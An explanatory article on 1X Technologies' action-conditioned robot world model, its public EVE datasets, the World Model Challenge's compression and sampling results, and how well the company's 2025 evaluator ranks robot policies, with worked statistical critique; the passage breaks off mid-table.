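# 1X's robot world model and the 1X World Model Challenge

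## What did 1X build and release in 2024, and why?

1X Technologies, founded in 2014 as Halodi Robotics, is a Norwegian-American company that builds humanoid robots for private homes. Its first humanoid, EVE, rolls on wheels, while the later NEO walks.

In 2024, 1X trained a neural network on recordings from its EVE robots to predict what a robot's camera would see next. It mainly wanted to use the network to test whether new robot software was better than the old without running every trial on a real robot. It also published a smaller set of recordings so that outsiders could work on the same prediction problem, and offered prize money. In June 2026, the company announced a World Model Lab to train such networks from the start on a mixture of web video, human video, simulation and robot data (1X, 2026).

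Suppose a robot has to carry a mug from the kitchen table to the sink. The program that turns its observations (camera pictures and joint positions) into movements is its *policy*. A *rollout* is one run of the policy from a given starting state, whether or not the mug reaches the sink. A *world model* is a learned program that predicts how the robot's observations will change, usually given the robot's actions. Given a picture of the mug and the command to close the gripper and lift, it should produce pictures of the mug going up. Many world models work with *tokens* instead of pixels. Each token is a whole number that stands for a small patch of the picture, and a separate program, the tokenizer, converts pictures into tokens and back.

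These pieces make it possible to run a rollout without a robot. In the notation of 1X's code repository, the policy π(aₜ | zₜ) picks an action aₜ given the current image tokens zₜ, and the world model p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) gives the probabilities of the next image tokens. The rollout starts from a real picture of the table. The policy chooses a movement, the world model predicts the next picture, and the policy uses that picture to choose its next movement. This repeats until the chore has succeeded or failed. Because each prediction builds on the one before, an early mistake carries over into later ones.

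### The evaluation problem

*1X World Model* (Monas and Jang, 2024), the 17 September post that presented the network, began with the difficulty of testing robots. (Eric Jang led the company's AI team, and Jack Monas worked on the world model.) When a robot has been trained on 1,000 tasks and developers train a new version of its policy, someone has to set out the mugs and laundry repeatedly for both versions to learn whether the new one is better at all 1,000.

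The post gives no figure for how much testing this takes, but 1X gave some in a June 2025 report on a later world model. According to that report, it takes hundreds to thousands of attempts to get statistically significant results for one version of a policy, and days to weeks to evaluate it fully across different homes. One round of training can produce dozens of versions. The number of attempts is about what basic statistics would predict. Telling a policy that succeeds 80% of the time on a single task from one that succeeds 85% of the time takes roughly 900 attempts with each, given the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference.

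Another problem is drift, in which a model's performance changes over time even though the model itself does not. Monas and Jang published a graph of a T-shirt-folding model that got worse over 50 days. They say that a slight change in background or lighting can make a policy worse within days. Once the room has changed, nobody can repeat the earlier experiment exactly. The graph covers only one model, and they do not explain how they separated the effect of lighting from other possible causes, such as wear in the robot's hands. Jang had made the same point in June at a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR. According to an attendee's notes, posted on the Japanese site Zenn as *1X*, he gave the example of a team that collects data on Sunday, then tests a model with 100 million parameters on Monday and one with a billion on Friday. The larger model does worse because it was tested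 later in the week.

Drift ruins comparisons made on different days, but it does much less damage if operators alternate between two policies on the same robot in the same room. 1X ran its own real-world comparisons this way by 2025, and the operators did not know which policy was running. This makes drift a somewhat weaker argument for a world model than it first seems. But testing with alternation is still expensive, and a team can't compare this month's policy with last year's without running last year's again.

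The larger goal was to establish "scaling laws". In language modelling, these let developers predict how much a model will improve with more data, computing power or parameters, and so justify the spending beforehand. Monas and Jang argued that robotics would need its own scaling laws before it could have a "ChatGPT moment", and that nobody can establish them if the way of measuring performance changes from week to week. In slides presented in 2025, 1X said that a company about to invest heavily in data and computing needs some way to relate its spending to capability. As a warning that more parameters are not always better, the slides compared Octo, a robot model with 93 million parameters, with one that has 55 billion.

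According to the notes on Zenn, Jang also argued that when a model learns a very large number of tasks, almost any new data helps with some of them, whereas with a few dozen tasks, most new data is irrelevant to what is being measured. On this view, scaling laws become visible at millions of tasks. No team can stage that many with real robots, so if he is right, the testing has to happen in some kind of simulation.

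### The case against physics simulators

Robotics already had simulators. Monas and Jang name Bullet, MuJoCo, Isaac Sim and Drake, which calculate motion from the equations of mechanics in a scene that someone has modelled by hand. They acknowledge that these simulators have an advantage, because an engineer can reset the scene exactly and test two control programs under identical conditions.

Monas and Jang object that most of these simulators suit rigid bodies and that every object in them takes manual work. They ask how one would simulate a robot hand opening a cardboard box of coffee filters, cutting fruit or unscrewing a frozen jar of preserves, or a robot dealing with people, who have intentions of their own. They say engineers end up with clean, sparse rooms unlike real homes, and that success on a few tasks there does not predict success on many tasks in the real world.

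Jang told VentureBeat that a door model downloaded from the internet is unlikely to have the same spring stiffness in its handle as the door the robot will encounter. A policy trained with the wrong stiffness may fail on the real door. Roboticists call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap, and it arises even with objects as rigid as doors.

1X's alternative was to learn the simulator from the robots' own recordings. If the recordings contain enough stiff handles and crumpled shirts, the network learns how they behave and nobody has to model them. Jang admitted to VentureBeat that a learned simulator can have a gap of its own when its training data is stale, but said fresh data would fix it, with no need to retune physics by hand. That is a fair answer, but it is in tension with the complaint about drift. Comparing policies over time requires a fixed test, which a frozen world model provides.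 Updating the model keeps it closer to current kitchens but changes the test. 1X would need to keep old versions and know what it was using each one to test.

Monas and Jang did not report running the same policies in a physics simulator, in their world model and on a robot to see whether the simulator or the world model better matched the results on the robot.

### The September 2024 model

1X was working on the network well before the post. In the abstract for a talk at the University of Pennsylvania that March, Jang (2024) promised an "early preview" of a generalist world model for humanoids. By September, 1X had spent a year gathering what Monas and Jang call thousands of hours of data from EVE robots as they drove around, handled objects and interacted with people. According to the post, the robots did this in homes and offices, but Jang told VentureBeat that all of the data came from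 1X's own offices, where a team of operators helped to annotate and filter it. The difference matters because 1X wants to sell robots to households, and a simulator trained on data from a handful of offices may simulate homes poorly.

The network takes in recent video and a series of robot actions, and produces the video that should follow. It is *action-conditioned*, meaning that its predictions depend on the exact movements commanded, whereas a text-to-video generator such as OpenAI's Sora works from a written description. Action-conditioning is what matters for testing policies, because two policies for the mug chore would both fit the description "pick up the mug" but may differ only by two centimetres in where the gripper closes.

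Monas and Jang showed this control in a set of clips. They ran the model from the same opening frames with four different action sequences, including moving toward a left-hand door, moving toward a right-hand door and playing air guitar, and got a different future each time. In another set, the robot faces several boxes, and three action sequences lead to three different grasps. In each clip, the grasped boxes rise with the gripper while the others stay put. Other clips show drawers, curtains, laundry and dropped objects, and a long one shows the robot folding a whole T-shirt, which a rigid-body simulator handles badly. They state that the examples of action control were not in the training data.

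1X also reported the model's failures. Objects changed shape or colour while the robot handled them, and sometimes vanished. Objects that were partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle became distorted as the video went on. In one clip a spoon falls to the table when the gripper releases it, but in another a plate stays hanging in the air. When EVE stood in front of a mirror, the predicted reflection did not copy the robot's movements.

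Some of these errors matter more than others for 1X's purpose of evaluating policies. The mirror error hardly matters for most chores, but the floating plate could hide a policy's mistakes. A policy that tends to let go of plates too early will break them on a real robot and score badly, but it may look harmless in a world model where plates can float. A vanishing mug is just as much of a problem, because nobody can judge whether the robot put it in the sink. A reader would therefore first want to know how often such errors occurred, but the post doesn't give a number. It contains demonstrations chosen by the people who built the model, and no measured accuracy of any kind: no error rate for the physics, no score on held-out video, and no comparison between success in the model and success on a robot. Monas and Jang also don't describe a run in which a policy reacted to predicted frames in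 the loop set out above. In the clips on action control, they fixed the actions beforehand. They wrote that training policies entirely inside the model would follow once evaluation worked.

1X did not publish the architecture of this model either. The post describes only the inputs and outputs, and Jang told VentureBeat only that the company was "actively investigating multiple methods" for world modelling and video generation. The architecture in 1X's June 2025 report is for the later evaluator, so it can't be assumed to describe the 2024 system.

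Jang was less sure of the approach than the September post might suggest. At the June workshop, he listed several open questions, including whether predicting future images wastes parameters. Much of what a camera will see next is unpredictable in detail and irrelevant to the task, such as the exact folds of a curtain. A network that uses its capacity to predict those folds has less left to predict whether the door is open. He also asked whether developers who ultimately care about actions should scale up policies instead.

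### The public data

1X released the data on 18 June 2024, according to its repository, three months before the September post about the model. Jang announced the release at the CVPR workshop along with the 1X World Model Challenge, a public contest with three planned stages called compression, sampling and evaluation. Every version of the data contains about 100 hours or slightly more of first-person video from EVE, at most a twentieth of the "thousands of hours" used to train the internal model.

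| Version | Date (2024) | Tokenizer | Tokens | Size of decoded picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.0.1 | 18 June | image tokenizer, 1,000 possible values | 20×20 per frame | 160×160 pixels |
| v1.0 | 8 July | MAGVIT2, 2¹⁸ possible values | 16×16 per frame | 256×256 pixels |
| v1.1 | 29 July | MAGVIT2, as before | 16×16 per frame | 256×256 pixels |
| v2.0 | 5 November | NVIDIA Cosmos | three 32×32 grids per 17 frames | 256×256 pixels, plus raw video at 512×512 |

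In v1.0, 1X moved to MAGVIT2, which encoded larger pictures in fewer tokens but increased the vocabulary from 1,000 to 262,144 possible values per token. A frame of 256 tokens takes up 576 bytes, compared with almost 200,000 for the uncompressed picture. 1X also began to supply raw action data with v1.0. For v1.1, dated 29 July in the commit history of its *worldmodel* repository, the company removed pauses and discontinuous stretches of video and changed the cropping.

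*1X World Model* (Ho and Monas, 2024), a follow-up post of 5 November, announced v2.0, a new 100-hour dataset that replaced the old one. The company released the raw video for the first time and worked with the chip maker NVIDIA to tokenize the recordings with NVIDIA's Cosmos tokenizer, which compresses time as well as space. Cosmos turns 17 frames, a little over half a second of video at 30 frames a second, into three grids of tokens, one for the first frame and one for each following group of eight. That makes 3,072 tokens, or about 180 per frame, compared with 256 for MAGVIT2. *Generative World Modelling for Humanoids* (Mereu, Scannell and colleagues, 2025), an outside team's account of its work on the challenge, reports about 306,000 training samples of 34 frames each. If the samples do not overlap, they total 96 hours, close to the advertised 100.

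Each frame of v2.0 comes with 25 numbers that describe the robot's body, all listed on 1X's dataset card. Twenty-one are joint positions: six for the hip, knee and ankle, seven for each arm and one for the neck. Two more record how far each hand has closed, and the last two are the robot's forward and turning speeds. 1X calls these values "states". The older v1.1 had a folder of "actions", which stored driving commands and the desired neck angle alongside the joint positions. The distinction matters because commands and measurements can differ. If EVE pushes against a stuck door, the command continues but the arm's measured position stops changing. A model given the measured positions for the coming seconds therefore gets information about the door that a policy's commands alone would not provide.

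EVE worked among people, and 1X began blurring their faces for privacy in v2.0. A file listing of 1X's *worldmodel* shows that the v1.1 folders were still in the public repository about three months later.

1X released the raw video under CC-BY-NC-SA 4.0, which allows people to copy and adapt it for non-commercial purposes if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. The tokenized data is under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. A business can train on the tokens and decode them into images with 1X's script, but these images have half the width and height of the raw video and lack the detail lost in tokenization.

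1X also released some trained networks with the data. These are baselines, meant as starting points for contestants, and are separate from the model in the September clips, though VentureBeat wrote that the company was releasing "its models and weights". One is a language model in the style of Meta's Llama that predicts image tokens as if they were words. It works only with v0.0.1, as 1X warns on its page, because the tokenizer changed three weeks later. The other two follow the design of Genie, a world model from Google DeepMind, and have 35 million and 138 million parameters. 1X's code trains them on video alone, without the actions, though the company notes that adding actions would be easy. As released, the Genie baselines can continue a video of EVE reaching for a door, but they can't be used to predict what would happen if EVE reached for a different one.

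## How does the World Model Challenge work, and what did its winners achieve?

1X planned the challenge in three stages. In the compression stage, contestants predict the tokens of a future image from EVE's camera, and in the sampling stage they generate the image itself. In the evaluation stage, which Monas and Jang called their "holy grail", contestants would rank several policies before anyone ran them on a robot. Outside teams have competed in compression and sampling, but 1X appears never to have opened the evaluation stage.

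According to the notes on Zenn, 1X chose a public contest over an academic benchmark because Jang thought the people qualified to help far outnumbered academic researchers. He named two inspirations: a prize contest for reading ancient scrolls and the commaVQ challenge from comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems.

### Why prediction loss came first

The compression stage scores a model's predictions and doesn't require anyone to compress a file. A model that predicts well can also compress well, because a method called arithmetic coding can store each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token given a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token given a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. The average number of bits per token is the *cross-entropy loss*, though machine-learning code normally computes it with natural logarithms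 instead of base-2 logarithms.

In the *commaVQ challenge*, which ended in July 2024, comma.ai offered $500 to whoever could best compress 5,000 minutes of driving video without losing any data. The company had already turned each frame into 128 tokens, for a total of about 915 megabytes. A standard compression program shrank the data by a factor of 1.6, and better general-purpose programs reached 2.2 or 2.3. An entry that combined arithmetic coding with a GPT, a network that predicts the next token, reached 2.6. The winner, also a neural network, reached 3.4.

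Monas and Jang wrote that they started here because, although there are many ways to build a world model, nearly all large-scale deep learning depends on reducing a loss. In its slides for the 2025 contest, 1X added that language and vision models had scaled up by optimising a simple token-prediction loss, and proposed doing the same for robotics. Measuring the loss is also easy and doesn't require a robot.

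The weakness of the loss is that it counts every token equally. If a mug takes up four of the 256 tokens in a picture, a model can improve its score more by better predicting the carpet than by tracking the mug. A somewhat lower loss therefore doesn't necessarily make a model better at evaluating policies, though a model with the lowest possible loss would be an excellent simulator.

### The 2024 compression task

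Each example consisted of 16 frames taken half a second apart, and the model had to predict each frame's tokens from the frames before it. It always received the true earlier frames rather than its own predictions, so the score did not measure the build-up of errors that makes long rollouts difficult.

A model that gives a probability to each of a token's 262,144 possible values has to output 67 million numbers for a single frame, about 268 megabytes at four bytes each. 1X avoided this by splitting each token into two parts with 512 possible values each. The model predicts the parts separately and is trained on the sum of the two losses.

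The split makes predictions less accurate because the model can't represent which parts belong together. Suppose the next token is equally likely to be (10, 300) or (400, 20). The best separate predictions give each of these pairs a probability of only one quarter, and assign the other half to (10, 20) and (400, 300), which never occur. 1X acknowledged that a model without the split should score better, but deliberately held everyone to the same restriction.

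A model that assigns equal probability to every token value has a loss of 2 × ln 512 = 12.48, using natural logarithms. Dividing a loss by ln 2 gives bits per token, and multiplying that by the 256 tokens in a frame and dividing by eight gives bytes per frame. The last column of the table shows the number of equally likely values that would give the same loss.

| | Loss | Bytes per frame | Equally likely values per token |
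|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 12.48 | 576 | 262,144 |
| 1X baseline, 35 million parameters | 8.99 | 415 | about 8,000 |
| 1X baseline, 138 million parameters | 8.79 | 406 | about 6,600 |
| Target for the $10,000 prize | 8.0 | 369 | about 3,000 |

The baselines are the Genie-style networks that 1X released with the data. Their input is 16 frames of 256 tokens each, and comparing every token with every other would take almost 17 million comparisons. The networks reduce this to about 1.1 million by alternating between layers that compare tokens within a frame and layers that compare the same position across frames. They also fill in many tokens of a frame at once. Jang justified this design by saying that language models, which produce one token at a time, are too slow to run in real time. The larger baseline takes 0.075 seconds per frame on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

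That baseline picks exactly the right token only 3.2% of the time, though a wrong token may decode to a patch that looks almost the same. The target was still demanding. Roughly quadrupling the number of parameters lowered the loss by 0.20, and a contestant had to lower it by another 0.79. If the trend held, that would take about 30 billion parameters. Two data points are too few for a reliable forecast, but they suggest that a somewhat bigger copy of the baseline would not have won.

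The baseline losses also come from the public validation set, while the target applied to a private test set. 1X warned that the training data contains sequences similar to those in the validation set, so a program could do reasonably well by finding the most similar training clip and copying what came next. It banned this method and said the private test set penalised it. Contestants could use outside data. They had to email their source code to 1X, which ran it itself. Their models could use the robot's earlier actions but not its future ones.

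The $10,000 prize was still on offer in November 2024. In *Update app.py*, a revision of the challenge's web page from about March 2025, Monas promised to honour it for another six months. The challenge pages of 1X and its later partner name no winner, so the prize may well have lapsed unclaimed. 1X also advertised $10,000 for the sampling stage but changed the task before publishing full criteria, and there is no sign that anyone received that money either.

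### The 2025 rounds and their compression results

1X ran the new version with OpenDriveLab, a research group that organises robotics and driving contests, in two rounds tied to the computer-vision conferences CVPR and ICCV. The prizes were smaller than before. A team from Duke University won the CVPR round and received $3,000. Revontuli, a team with members from universities in Finland and Scotland and from two companies, won both ICCV awards, which offered $3,000 for the champion and $5,000 for innovation.

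For the compression challenge, 1X switched to the Cosmos tokens. A model receives the three grids for 17 frames and must predict the three grids for the next 17, a little over half a second of video. It also receives the robot's joint positions and speeds for both the past and the future frames. The score is *top-500 cross-entropy*, which is calculated from only the 500 values that the model rates most likely for each token.

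Revontuli scored 6.64, Duke 7.50 and the next entry 7.99. These scores cannot be compared with the 2024 target of 8.0, which carried a $10,000 prize. Cosmos tokens have about 64,000 possible values instead of 262,144, and most tokens cover eight frames instead of one. The models also had information about future movement that the 2024 rules withheld, and the loss is calculated differently.

Liu, Chu and Chen explain in *Effective World Modeling for Humanoid Robots* that Duke used a fairly small convolutional network with 72 million parameters, a design that works mainly with local patterns. Revontuli used the same general design as 1X's baselines, a transformer that alternates between space and time, and added the robot's states. Mereu and colleagues trained it from scratch in under 17 hours. The model predicts one grid at a time and uses each predicted grid as input for the next.

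This lets errors build up, which the 2024 task avoided. Mereu and colleagues' model had a lower loss when it received the true earlier grids than when it relied on its own predictions. They tried to narrow the gap by mixing the model's predictions into its training, but this made no meaningful difference. A problem that appears within half a second should matter far more in a simulated chore that lasts a minute.

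In *1X world model challenge*, Sheth describes running NVIDIA's Cosmos, a large general world model, on the compression task without further training. The results were poor, which he attributed to the model having learned from a different version of the tokenizer than the one 1X used. The pictures improved when he encoded the raw video with the tokenizer the model had been trained on.

### The sampling task

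In 2024, the sampling task was to predict the next picture, half a second ahead. In the 2025 version, the model must predict a single 512×512 picture two seconds ahead. It receives 17 frames of video and the robot's states for all 77 frames, ending with the one it must predict. Monas wrote that 1X lengthened the interval to emphasise control by actions. The scene may hardly change in half a second, so a model can do well without using the robot's movements. In two seconds, EVE can turn its body or lift a mug off the table.

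1X scores the picture by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. The calculation takes the difference between the predicted and the true value of every pixel, squares it and averages the squares to get the mean squared error (MSE). Then

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE),

where MAX is the highest pixel value, normally 255. The result is in decibels (dB), and higher is better. Turned around, the formula gives a typical pixel error of 255 × 10^(−PSNR/20). (It is a root-mean-square error, so large misses weigh more heavily.)

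Revontuli's winning score of 23.00 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 18 on the scale from 0 to 255. Duke's 21.56 dB corresponds to about 21, and the next entry's 18.51 dB to about 30. In November 2024, 1X wrote that competitive entries should reach around 26.5 dB, an error of about 12, but that was for predicting the next frame, so it isn't a fair comparison for predicting a picture two seconds ahead. A better comparison would be the score for repeating the last picture received, which neither winning team reports.

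Duke adapted a 466-million-parameter video model that had been trained on RealEstate10K, a collection of video tours of homes. The team added layers that adjust the model's internal signals according to the robot's pose. The model generates 15 images, one for every fourth frame, to reach the target. Training took about a month on eight NVIDIA A5000 graphics cards. Liu and colleagues show a common failure in which an object disappears partway through the sequence, as also happens in 1X's own clips.

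Revontuli began with a much larger model, Wan 2.2, which has five billion parameters and normally makes video from a text description and one image. The team left the text blank, gave the model several opening frames instead of one, and fed in the robot's states so that the joint positions at each moment influence the matching part of the video. It then used a technique called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of all five billion parameters.

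Mereu and colleagues say that they reached first place in 36 hours, an order of magnitude faster than Duke. They were that much faster in elapsed time, but they used 32 of NVIDIA's B200 chips, each far more powerful than an A5000, so they may well have used more computation in total. Their result does show that a general video model can be adapted to one robot quickly, with only 100 hours of that robot's video.

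Both teams scored much higher on the validation set than on the test set. Duke's validation score was above 25 dB, almost 4 dB higher than its test score. Revontuli's winning model had also trained on the validation data, so its validation score of 26.62 dB doesn't show how well it predicts unseen data. The team estimates that the extra data added 0.58 dB to its leaderboard score. The data wasn't essential, though, because a run without it reached 23.04 dB after the deadline, with more computation for each picture.

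### Why blurred pictures score better

Both teams raised their scores by making their pictures blurrier. Duke blurred each finished picture and adjusted its range of brightness and colour to match the earlier frames, which added about 1.6 dB. (Mereu and colleagues give the gain as 1.2 dB.) Revontuli tried the same procedure, but got better results by generating 20 different predictions of the same moment and averaging them.

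For example, a pixel might be equally likely to be black (0) or white (255) because a white mug may or may not have moved in front of a dark cupboard. If a model predicts black or white, its squared error is 0 half the time and 255² the other half, for an average of 255²/2. If it predicts grey, it is always off by 127.5, so its squared error is always 255²/4. Predicting grey therefore halves the expected squared error, which raises PSNR by 10 log₁₀ 2, or about 3 dB.

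The same holds for any uncertain pixel. If a model's guesses vary in the same way as the real outcomes, with variance σ², a single guess has an expected squared error of 2σ². Averaging n guesses reduces this to σ² + σ²/n, because it cancels most of the variation in the guesses but not the variation in the real outcomes. For 20 guesses, this predicts a gain of at most about 2.8 dB over a single guess.

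| Predictions averaged | PSNR, validation (dB) | PSNR, test (dB) | LPIPS, validation | FID, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.63 | 21.05 | 0.137 | 40 |
| 5 | 24.52 | 22.11 | 0.165 | 71 |
| 20 | 24.88 | 22.42 | 0.201 | 91 |

Revontuli's gain was 2.25 dB on the validation set, not far below that limit, but only 1.37 dB on the test set. This suggests that more of the error on the test set came from mistakes that all 20 predictions shared, which averaging can't remove.

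Meanwhile, the pictures became less realistic. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person, and FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones. Lower scores are better on both, and both got much worse. Structural similarity, another measure, improved along with PSNR despite the blur. Averaging does less damage than ordinary blurring because it mainly smears the regions where the predictions disagree, such as the robot's moving arms.

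Blurring raised scores enough to affect the ranking. The Revontuli model in the table scored 21.05 dB on the test set with one unblurred prediction, below the 21.56 dB Duke achieved with blurred pictures. Duke's lead of about 3 dB over the runner-up at CVPR was too large for blurring alone to explain, since it was roughly twice what Duke gained from blurring.

The averaged picture is unsuitable for a simulator. If the gripper holds the mug in half of the 20 predictions and the mug has slipped back onto the table in the other half, the average contains two half-transparent mugs. A policy that receives this picture has to act on an impossible scene, and a judge can't tell whether the robot succeeded. Separate predictions would show that the policy drops the mug about half the time, which the developer needs to know. Mereu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging suits PSNR and that the best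 way to use such a model for decisions remains an open question.

PSNR also penalizes errors in small objects only lightly. For example, a mug might cover 40×40 pixels and differ from the table behind it by 60 brightness levels. Removing only the mug from a prediction that scores 23.0 dB would lower the score by less than 0.3 dB. Blurring the picture would raise a contestant's score several times as much as keeping the mug in it.

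Cross-entropy doesn't reward this kind of hedging. A model minimizes its expected loss on the black-or-white pixel by giving black and white a probability of one half each, while predicting grey results in a high loss. In this respect, the compression stage tests a simulator better than the sampling stage, even though sampling produces the pictures that a policy would use.

### The evaluation stage

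The evaluation stage would have tested the ranking of policies directly. In an early draft of the 2025 challenge page, Monas wrote that contestants would receive many policies for one task and rank them by expected performance, and 1X would compare this with the real ranking. The winner would earn 20 points, against 10 each for compression and sampling, and the evaluation score would also be the first tie-breaker.

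The evaluation stage appears never to have run. The revised page from about March 2025 and 1X's CVPR slides describe only compression and sampling, and OpenDriveLab's leaderboards for both rounds have columns for only those two stages. Revontuli won with 20 points, exactly the value of two first places. The September 2024 post still listed the evaluation stage under "Coming Soon" in July 2026, but that is weak evidence by itself because the post is old and nobody has updated it.

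The effort required may be part of the explanation. To score a contestant's ranking of policies, 1X would first need the true ranking, which means running every policy on real robots, hundreds of times if the differences are small. It would also have to give outsiders its policies or a way to run them inside the contestants' own world models. 1X tested its own world model as a policy evaluator in 2025, and GigaAI included policy evaluation in a contest for outside teams in 2026.

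Without that stage, the challenge could not show whether Revontuli's 1.44 dB lead over Duke meant its model would be better at picking the best policy. In July 2026, *GigaWorld-1*, a study of world models as evaluators, described the properties that make them reliable in that role as still "poorly understood".

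## How well does 1X's model predict robot performance, and what is it used for now?

Only 1X has published tests of whether its approach can rank policies. In June 2025 it presented a new world model, 1XWM, which predicts both what the camera will see and whether an attempt at a task will succeed. 1X compared the predictions with trials on real robots, and policies that did clearly better in the model tended to do better on the robot too. But the comparisons covered a single task, and 1X published too few numbers to show how often the model ranks the worse policy higher. Since January 2026, 1X has also used the name 1XWM for a different system, which controls NEO.

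### How the 2025 evaluator works

Suppose 1X is testing whether a new policy can pick up a mug in a kitchen. The world model takes a few real camera frames of the kitchen and the policy's proposed movements. One encoder compresses the frames into a numerical code, and another does the same for the movements. The main network combines the two and predicts codes for the next four seconds. A decoder turns these codes into video, and another output scores the predicted frames to estimate how the attempt will end.

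To train the value output, 1X labelled recorded attempts by their results. The final frame gets +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A frame k steps earlier gets the same sign but a magnitude of γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The value is therefore close to zero early in an attempt, when the robot could still succeed or fail, and moves towards +1 or −1 as the outcome becomes clear.

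1X trained the network first on web video and then on recordings from its own robots. The compressed codes let 1X combine data from EVE and NEO, even though the two robots have different bodies.

For chores that take longer than four seconds, 1X doesn't explain how it joins several predictions into one attempt, or whether the policy then chooses its next movements from predicted frames.

### Predicting success and failure

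1X used three tasks to measure how often the model correctly predicted whether an attempt would succeed. It calls this accuracy "alignment", which is unrelated to the term's meaning in AI safety.

| Task | Robot | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Airfryer | NEO | Pull out the tray with the right hand, drop an object in with the left, and push the tray back, with no miss at any step |
| Arcade | EVE | Grasp an object and drop it into the opening at the top of a station |
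| Shelf | EVE | Follow a command to move an object to another quarter of a shelf unit, and leave it upright |

For the Airfryer and Arcade tasks, 1X trained the model on between 10% and 100% of its data, with equal numbers of successes and failures, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy on both rose with more data. With little data, the model's videos showed NEO pulling the whole air fryer off the counter, as if the appliance and its tray were one object, but with more data they showed the tray sliding out.

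1X gives exact figures only for the Shelf task. After training on about 216 million video tokens from that task, the model was right 63.06% of the time. When 1X added 1.46 billion tokens from Arcade, accuracy on Shelf rose to 71.17%. The company concludes that the model can apply what it learns about grasping and collisions in one task to another.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The two percentages exactly match 70 and 79 correct predictions out of 111, so the test probably had 111 attempts or a multiple of that. If it had 111, the model made nine more correct predictions with the extra data, and the 71% figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so much of the improvement could be due to chance. Even the better model was wrong about nearly three in ten attempts.

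### Why the model needs to learn from failures

1X compared several kinds of training data, including recordings of people, of robots under human remote control, and of robots playing with objects at random. It found that recordings of its policies acting on their own helped accuracy most, and that it was critical to include failed attempts. It gives no figures for this comparison.

When its training data contained no failures, the model's predictions were too optimistic. Objects shifted into positions where the robot could handle them more easily, grippers picked things up from too far away, and obstacles got in the way less than they should have. A network that learns which video usually follows which movements can be expected to make this error. If the mug rises in every recording where the gripper closes near it, a rising mug is the most likely continuation even when the gripper is two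 centimetres off. Other groups' models make the same error. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), the robot should have failed to lift a milk carton, but the predicted video showed a clean lift.

1X also had operators fail on purpose, but this didn't help because the staged failures had obvious patterns that the policies' real failures lacked. An operator trying to miss a mug may miss it by a wide margin, while a policy often misses narrowly, and narrow misses are harder to predict.

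This creates a problem for testing new policies, because the failures in the training data come from older policies and a new policy may fail in new ways. 1X can add the new failures later, but only after running the policy on real robots. Adding failures also doesn't necessarily make a model better at telling good actions from bad ones. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that adding fresh policy failures cut a model's optimism by 12.4 percentage points but lowered its scores for both successful and failing actions.

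### Comparing policies on a real robot

To check the evaluator's rankings, 1X ran policies on the Arcade task for ten minutes at a time. Staff put the cube back whenever the robot failed three grasps in a row or reached a state it couldn't recover from. All trials were double-blind, and each experiment used one robot in one setting with policies chosen at random, which limits the effect of drift.

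1X scored each policy with the formula

score = (successes − 3 × resets + 0.3 × attempts) / attempts.

1X says its scoring formula penalises human intervention and rewards more frequent attempts. As printed, the formula doesn't reward more frequent attempts, because 0.3 × attempts divided by attempts is always 0.3. A policy with 20 successes and two resets in 40 attempts scores 0.65. A policy working at half the speed, with 10 successes and one reset in 20 attempts, gets the same score.

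1X first used the evaluator to choose between checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved at different points in training. Even an imperfect evaluator is useful here because, according to 1X, the error that imitation learning minimises typically doesn't predict how well a robot will perform. For two policy designs, the company found that a checkpoint that scored significantly higher than another in the world model was also likely to score higher on the robot, though the size of the gap could differ.

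1X then compared designs, which gives more data because every checkpoint of one design can be compared with every checkpoint of the other. The evaluator rated policies that receive the robot's joint positions higher than those that receive only images, and a larger image-processing network higher than a smaller one. Real trials gave the same ranking in both cases. 1X also compared two methods of choosing an action from a policy's output, across four designs. The evaluator rated one method slightly higher in all four, and 1X says this generally held on the robot.

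Repeating a comparison in this way reduces random error but not a bias that all the repetitions share. If the world model overrates the kind of movement that one method produces, it will do so for all four designs. The real trials guard against this, but 1X ran them selectively. In the joint-position experiment, it tested the checkpoints that the evaluator rated most and least promising, and for the image networks it compared only the most promising checkpoints. The highest- and lowest-rated checkpoints are easier to rank than those in between, so these trials probably make the evaluator look more reliable than it would be on a typical pair.

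1X describes the correlation between the model and reality as "high" but gives no correlation coefficient. The usual one is Pearson's, which *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes as a measure of how closely predicted and real success rates follow a straight line. 1X's charts instead show the model's predicted success rate beside the real task score. The task score also depends on resets, so readers can compare the direction of the two curves but can't tell whether a predicted success rate of 60% means 60% on the robot.

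### Can a model with 70% accuracy pick the better policy 90% of the time?

1X says that a world model with 70% accuracy can pick the better of two policies 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 percentage points. The company shows no derivation and doesn't say how many simulated attempts this would take.

The claim can be true, given enough attempts and the right kind of errors. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time about successes and also 70% of the time about failures. A policy with a real success rate p then has a predicted success rate of

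q = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

Policies that really succeed 50% and 65% of the time appear to succeed 50% and 56% of the time. The errors have shrunk the gap from 15 points to 6, and it takes more attempts to detect a smaller gap. For success rates near 50%, the number of attempts n that each policy needs for a 90% chance of the right ranking is about

n = 1.28² × 0.5 / d²,

where d is the gap and 1.28 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 90% of the time.

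| Accuracy of the evaluator | Apparent gap (points) | Attempts needed per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 3.9 | about 540 |
| 70% | 6 | about 230 |
| 80% | 9 | about 100 |
| 90% | 12 | about 57 |
| 100%, or a real robot | 15 | about 37 |

With only 37 simulated attempts per policy, a model with 70% accuracy would pick the better policy about 70% of the time. But simulated attempts need no robot or operator, so running 230 per policy should be feasible. Fewer may be enough in practice. 1X points out that it can start both policies from identical states, so a mug in an awkward position counts against both and much of the luck cancels out.

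The weak point is the assumption that the model makes the same errors about both policies. Consider 100 attempts by each of two policies, where the model is right about 70 attempts in both cases:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 65 | 50 |
| Real successes that the model predicts | 46 | 45 |
| Real failures that it mistakes for successes | 11 | 25 |
| Total predicted successes | 57 | 70 |

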